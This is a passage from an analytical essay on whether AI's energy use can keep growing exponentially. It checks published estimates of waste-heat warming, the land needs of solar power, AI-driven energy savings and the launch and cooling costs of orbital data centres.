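Computing will eventually reach limits too, but it has much more room to improve. If the other processes improved as fast as computing, they would run out of possible efficiency gains within a few years. They can still get cheaper in other ways, such as through cheaper construction, and their output can grow exponentially for a long time if people build more plants. But building them takes more steel, land and labour, which a society short of resources would lack.

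Long-lived equipment slows progress further. Suppose a new model uses 30% less energy than the old one, and owners replace the same number of machines each year. If the machines last five years, like AI chips, the whole fleet uses 30% less energy after five years. If they last 40 years, as many ammonia plants do, owners have replaced only an eighth of them by then, and total energy use has fallen by less than 4%. Replacing equipment early would save energy sooner but require more capital during the shortage.

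Kurzweil's best answer is that AI will also do physical work. In his Economist article, he expects robots to lower the cost of labour and of extracting raw materials, which would make almost anything cheaper to build. This could matter more than any single discovery about solar cells or crops, since most of the cost of a solar farm or desalination plant is in building and financing it. But many robots would have to be built first, and their factories would compete for the same metals, chips and electricity.

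New solar farms and desalination plants would also need permission to build. A solar farm needs permits and a grid connection, and a desalination plant needs somewhere to discharge its brine. AI can prepare the applications in minutes, but a county still has to hold hearings, and residents may vote against the project. Econlib makes a similar objection to Kurzweil's hopes for medicine, saying he seems unaware of how much power regulators have over which drugs people may use.

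## What limits remain after a century of growth, on Earth or in space?

Most of the shortages described so far come from slow construction or local scarcity, and people can relieve them by building power stations, pipes and farms. Physics also sets limits on energy use that no amount of construction can raise. These limits are far above present use, but exponential growth approaches them much sooner than their size suggests.

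### Why a much larger resource buys little time

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when energy demand would reach five such ceilings. If demand is D₀ today and grows continuously at a rate r, it is D₀e^(rt) after t years. Setting this equal to a ceiling C and solving for t gives

t = ln(C/D₀) / r.

The time growth takes to reach a ceiling is the logarithm of the ratio of the ceiling to the starting level, divided by the growth rate. At 15% a year, doubling the ceiling adds 4.6 years of growth, and raising it a thousandfold adds 46.

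The calculation starts from the world's total energy use, 633 exajoules a year:

| Ceiling | Size compared with present yearly use | Reached at 1% growth | Reached at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight that reaches Earth | 8,600 times | 910 years | 60 years |
| Waste heat brings Earth's surface to 100 °C | 22,000 times | 1,000 years | 67 years |
| All deuterium in the oceans used up | 25 billion times | 1,930 years | 147 years |
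| The Sun's whole output | 19 trillion times | 3,060 years | 204 years |
| Expansion to other stars at the speed of light | – | 4,360 years | 237 years |

Deuterium is a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could use as fuel. The formula for stocks given earlier applies to it. The oceans hold enough for 25 billion years at the present rate of energy use, but if use grew 15% a year, it would run out in a century and a half.

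The last row is for a civilisation that has used up the Sun's output and needs other stars. The number of stars within reach rises with the cube of the distance, so for energy use to grow by 15% a year, the distance to the frontier has to grow by 5% a year. Once the frontier is 20 light-years away, it would have to move at the speed of light to keep up that rate. Expansion could continue after that, but energy use would grow at most with the cube of time, which is slower than any exponential.

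The paper calls collecting solar power in space "the obvious next step". Steven Smith works at Blue Origin, a rocket company that has applied to launch data centres into orbit and would benefit if readers agreed. The paper's arithmetic is easy to check and is correct, so any weakness must be in its assumptions.

### Which energy use grows by 15%?

Nachtrieb and Smith put the recent growth of data centres' electricity use at 15%, close to the IEA's 17% for 2025. The formula applies that rate to all 633 exajoules of world energy use, as if the energy used by cars, steelworks and home heating were growing as fast as that used by data centres. By the same paper's figures, world energy use has grown by only about 2% a year since 1964.

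Data centres used 485 TWh (1.75 exajoules) in 2025, about one 360th of total energy use. Starting the calculation from this smaller figure delays the date of reaching each limit on a flow by ln(360)/0.15 ≈ 39 years. Data centres would then heat the planet to boiling point in 106 years and need the Sun's whole output in 243. Nachtrieb and Smith also run a simulation in which AI grows by 15% a year and everything else by 2%. In that simulation, the deuterium runs out in 2200, about 27 years later than under the simple formula.

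Thirty-nine years make little difference to the argument. Whether 15% growth can last a century matters much more, but the model can't be used to test this because the growth rate is one of its inputs. Several things named in the paper could slow AI first, including expensive electricity, more efficient computers and a shortage of new human-written text to train on. The paper is best read as proof that 15% growth on Earth has to end within about a century, without establishing when or why it will.

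### How much waste heat can Earth take?

Heat would limit growth long before the boiling point. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that this heat could rival the energy from the Sun in less than two hundred years. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) adds that cutting greenhouse gases would not prevent this, because any non-renewable energy source produces waste heat.

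Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the warming. The power a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If P is the sunlight Earth absorbs, Q the added heat and T₀ the present surface temperature of 288 kelvin, the planet has to warm by

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/P)^(1/4) − 1]

before it again radiates as much as it receives. At present Q is about 0.04 watts per square metre, while greenhouse gases trap an extra 2.7 watts. Waste heat is therefore a negligible part of today's warming, except in some large cities.

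Earth absorbs about 3.8 million exajoules of sunlight a year. Waste heat equal to 1% of that, about 60 times present energy use, would warm the planet by 0.7 °C before feedbacks such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds. It would add 2.4 watts per square metre, nearly as much as greenhouse gases trap now. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by around 3 °C, including feedbacks. If waste heat caused the same warming per watt, it would warm the planet by nearly 2 °C.

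The table shows how soon each level of warming would arrive:

| Warming before feedbacks | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | All energy use grows 15% a year | Only data centres grow 15% a year | All energy use grows 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 °C | 1% | 27 years | 67 years | 205 years |
| 6 °C | 9% | 42 years | 81 years | 313 years |
| 42 °C | 72% | 56 years | 95 years | 419 years |
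| 85 °C (boiling) | 181% | 62 years | 101 years | 465 years |

Balbi and Lingam use the middle two as thresholds. They cite a study in which rapid warming of about 6 °C was enough to make ecosystems collapse worldwide. At about 42 °C, the planet could start losing its water permanently. Boiling comes five years earlier here than in the first table because Nachtrieb and Smith's result corresponds to a starting temperature of 255 kelvin, which Earth would have without its natural greenhouse effect.

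So data centres alone would reach the 1% level in about 67 years, by coincidence the same number as in the original claim about boiling. But money would probably run out first. The 1% level is 1.2 million gigawatts. AI hardware costs roughly $12.5 billion per gigawatt at the prices used earlier, and although chips get cheaper per calculation every year, that doesn't make them cheaper per watt. Filling that capacity would therefore cost $15,000 trillion. Replacing the hardware every five years would cost $3,000 trillion a year, while an economy that had grown by 3% a year until then would produce only about $800 trillion a year.

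The heat limit also allows a rough estimate of how much computing can still grow on Earth. A capacity of 1.2 million gigawatts is 40,000 times what AI chips needed at the end of 2025. Conventional chips might become about 200 times as efficient as the H100 before they stop improving, at which point they would still use far more energy per operation than the Landauer limit. Together, these would let computing grow 8-million-fold, or double 23 times. That would take 17 years at the present pace of one doubling every nine months, or 46 years at the pace of Moore's law. Growth would have to slow to about 17% a year to last a century within this limit.

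### Less heat from solar power, but more land

Solar power adds much less heat than fission or fusion. Most of the sunlight that falls on a field turns into heat anyway. A solar panel lets a computer use some of that energy first, and the only extra heat comes from light that the field would have reflected. All the heat from a reactor is extra, because the energy would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei.

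For ideal panels that convert all the light they absorb, Balbi and Lingam find that

extra heat / power supplied = (A − A_p) / (1 − A_p),

where A is the share of sunlight the planet reflects, about 0.3, and A_p the share the panels reflect. Perfectly black panels would therefore add 30% as much heat as the power they supply. Real panels do worse. If a panel converts 23% of the light and reflects 10%, and the grass under it reflected 20%, it adds about 0.4 units of heat for each unit of electricity. On bright desert sand the figure is about 1.1. A nuclear plant adds about three, because two-thirds of its heat never becomes electricity.

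If the electricity is solar, the limit is land instead. At the output per hectare given earlier, panels on 1% of the world's land would generate about 150,000 TWh a year, five times present electricity output. If data centres' electricity use grew by 15% a year, they would need all of that within 38 years. When they reached the 1% heat level, after 67 years, they would need panels on about 70% of all land, more than twice the area now used for farming.

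### Could AI save more energy than it uses?

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, start from the same heat limit and propose two ways round it. People could move computers off the planet, or they could use AI to reduce the waste heat from everything else. For the second, the paper writes the world's total rate of energy use as

present use − savings due to AI + energy used by AI,

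and argues that the savings will at first be much larger than the last term. If one joule of computing removed ten joules of waste elsewhere, more AI would mean less heat.

The ten-to-one rate is hypothetical, and the paper cites no measurement of it. The closest evidence is the IEA's figure of 13 exajoules a year, which is only a potential saving. The paper's main example is shipping. It says computing the best routes for more than 40,000 large ships would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours and save tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. It gives no source for either number, but the comparison is plausible because a tonne of ship fuel contains about 11,000 kilowatt-hours. However, ships burn only a few hundred million tonnes of fuel a year. Saving 3% of 200 million tonnes would reduce world energy use by less than 0.05%, and many ships already use weather routing.

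Zhu and Zhu expect the largest savings to come from reducing society's "internal friction", meaning bureaucracy, bad investments, miscommunication and war. Nobody has measured this friction in joules, and they don't try to. Most energy goes into heating buildings, moving vehicles and making materials such as steel, and people would still want these things under better management. Zhu and Zhu also treat the planet's heat limit as close without giving a number for it. The immediate heat problem comes instead from greenhouse gases, and people can cut those emissions without using less energy.

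The time gained from energy savings also grows only logarithmically with the amount saved. If AI saved the full 13 exajoules, data centres growing by 15% a year would use up the savings in about 14 years. If it somehow halved the world's energy use, the savings would last about 35 years. Zhu and Zhu expect cheaper production to raise demand, and warn that an economy run by AI could expand until its own energy use exceeded the savings. They therefore want a rule that total heat must never rise above today's level. Such a rule would protect the planet, but exponential growth in AI's energy use would have to stop once the savings ran out.

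### Data centres in orbit

The other way to escape Earth's limits is to move data centres into space. A satellite in a suitable orbit gets almost constant sunlight and needs no farmland, cooling water, grid connection or county planning approval. Philip Johnston, who runs the start-up Starcloud, says moving computing there "takes a huge burden off Earth's resources" (O'Callaghan, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space*). His company's first satellite, the size of a small fridge, carried an advanced Nvidia chip into orbit in November 2025.

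Google followed on 1 October 2026 with a satellite carrying four of its own AI chips. *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the satellite can run the chips for only 15 minutes at a time before they have to cool down. *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (Via Satellite, 2025) reports that Google's early research found no barrier in basic physics, but that cooling, fast links to the ground and reliability were still problems to solve.

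The plans are far larger than the tests. Blue Origin applied in March to launch 51,600 satellites. On 25 November the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million for a network called Starmind. Each would be 70 to 75 metres across, according to Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026). Amazon, which is building a rival satellite network, had objected that this would take "centuries", according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). SpaceX launched roughly 3,000 satellites in 2025, and at that rate a million would take over 300 years.

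SpaceX plans to launch the first Starmind satellites in late 2027, each with about 120 kilowatts of computing, according to *SpaceX获首张“太空数据中心许可证”，马斯克太空算力愿景更近了* (胡, 2026), published by the Chinese business news service Yicai. The licence requires SpaceX to start by November 2033, have 100,000 satellites in orbit two years later and have half a million by November 2038. Half a million would provide 60 GW, less than the 75 GW of power equipment developers have already ordered for off-grid US data centres. The full million satellites would provide 120 GW, four times what the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025. 胡 adds that satellite operators sometimes ask for more satellites than they plan to launch.

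### Getting rid of heat in a vacuum

Space is cold, but a vacuum carries no heat away from a chip, so a satellite can cool itself only by radiating. A flat panel that radiates from both sides sheds

2εσT⁴

watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvin, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10^-8) and ε, about 0.9 for a good coating, compares the panel with a perfect radiator. At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, this comes to about 830 watts. A 1 GW data centre would therefore need about 1.2 square kilometres of radiators, and somewhat more in practice because they also absorb heat from the Sun and Earth. At 340 kelvin it would need about 0.7, but the chips would have to run hotter.

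The solar panels have to be even larger than the radiators. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries 1,361 watts per square metre, so panels that convert 23% of it need 3.2 square kilometres per gigawatt. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) gives a peak of 150 kilowatts of computing per satellite, which would require roughly 480 square metres of panels and 180 of radiators. That is feasible. Cooling makes orbital data centres bigger and heavier, which is a problem mainly because it raises the cost of launching them.

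### What does it cost to launch a kilowatt?

SpaceX has cut its launch costs by 95% since 2008, to about $1,000 per kilogram, according to an ARK Invest estimate cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez. Data centres in space could compete with those on the ground if launch costs fell to $200 per kilogram, according to PPC Land's *Google targets 2027 for space based AI computing prototype launch*. At that price, a data centre in space would cost roughly as much per kilowatt per year as the energy for an equivalent one on the ground, according to a Google comparison quoted by 9to5Google. Launch costs would reach $200 in about ten years at the average pace since 2008. They would take 18 years at the slower pace from 1981 to 2021, when they fell from $54,500 to $1,500.

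Suppose a satellite weighs 20 kilograms per kilowatt of computing. Launching it costs $20,000 per kilowatt now and would cost $4,000 at Google's threshold. On the ground, a solar farm with enough batteries to run all night costs about $6,400 per kilowatt, by the earlier estimate. Launch costs would have to fall to $320 per kilogram to match that, before paying for the satellite's panels and radiators. The computing hardware, at around $12,500 per kilowatt, costs at least as much in orbit as on Earth.

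Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in January 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI within three years at the latest. This looks very unlikely. Electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of AI computing, so free power in orbit would save at most that much, and being unable to repair chips could easily cost more. Orbit makes more sense as a way to avoid hostile voters and queues for grid connections. But it also faces opposition. Astronomers petitioned against Starmind because its many satellites would interfere with their observations, and people in the space industry worry about collisions.

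### What orbital data centres still take from Earth

A satellite's chips still come from factories on the ground, and chips seem about as scarce as power in the United States. Sunlight in orbit would therefore relieve the power shortage but not the chip shortage.

Launches need surprisingly little fuel. SpaceX's Starship burns roughly 1,100 tonnes of methane per launch and should eventually carry about 100 tonnes, which is 5 megawatts of computing at 20 kilograms per kilowatt. Zhu and Zhu warn that a satellite has to work long enough to make up for the heat of its own launch. The methane releases about 15 gigawatt-hours, which 5 megawatts of solar panels would generate in just over four months. Making the satellite and liquefying the rocket's oxygen would lengthen this, but a satellite that worked for five years would very probably make up for it all.

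Labour and capital are harder to save. Starship made only its fifteenth flight in November 2026, when SpaceX recovered the upper stage for the first time but not the booster. If satellites last five years, keeping a million in orbit means launching 200,000 a year, or about 13 full Starships every day. That would take a large permanent workforce to build and launch rockets, and a steady supply of new chips. If a crisis on Earth drew those workers and that money away for five years, nearly all the computing in orbit would be lost, while owners on the ground could keep repairing and running old machines.
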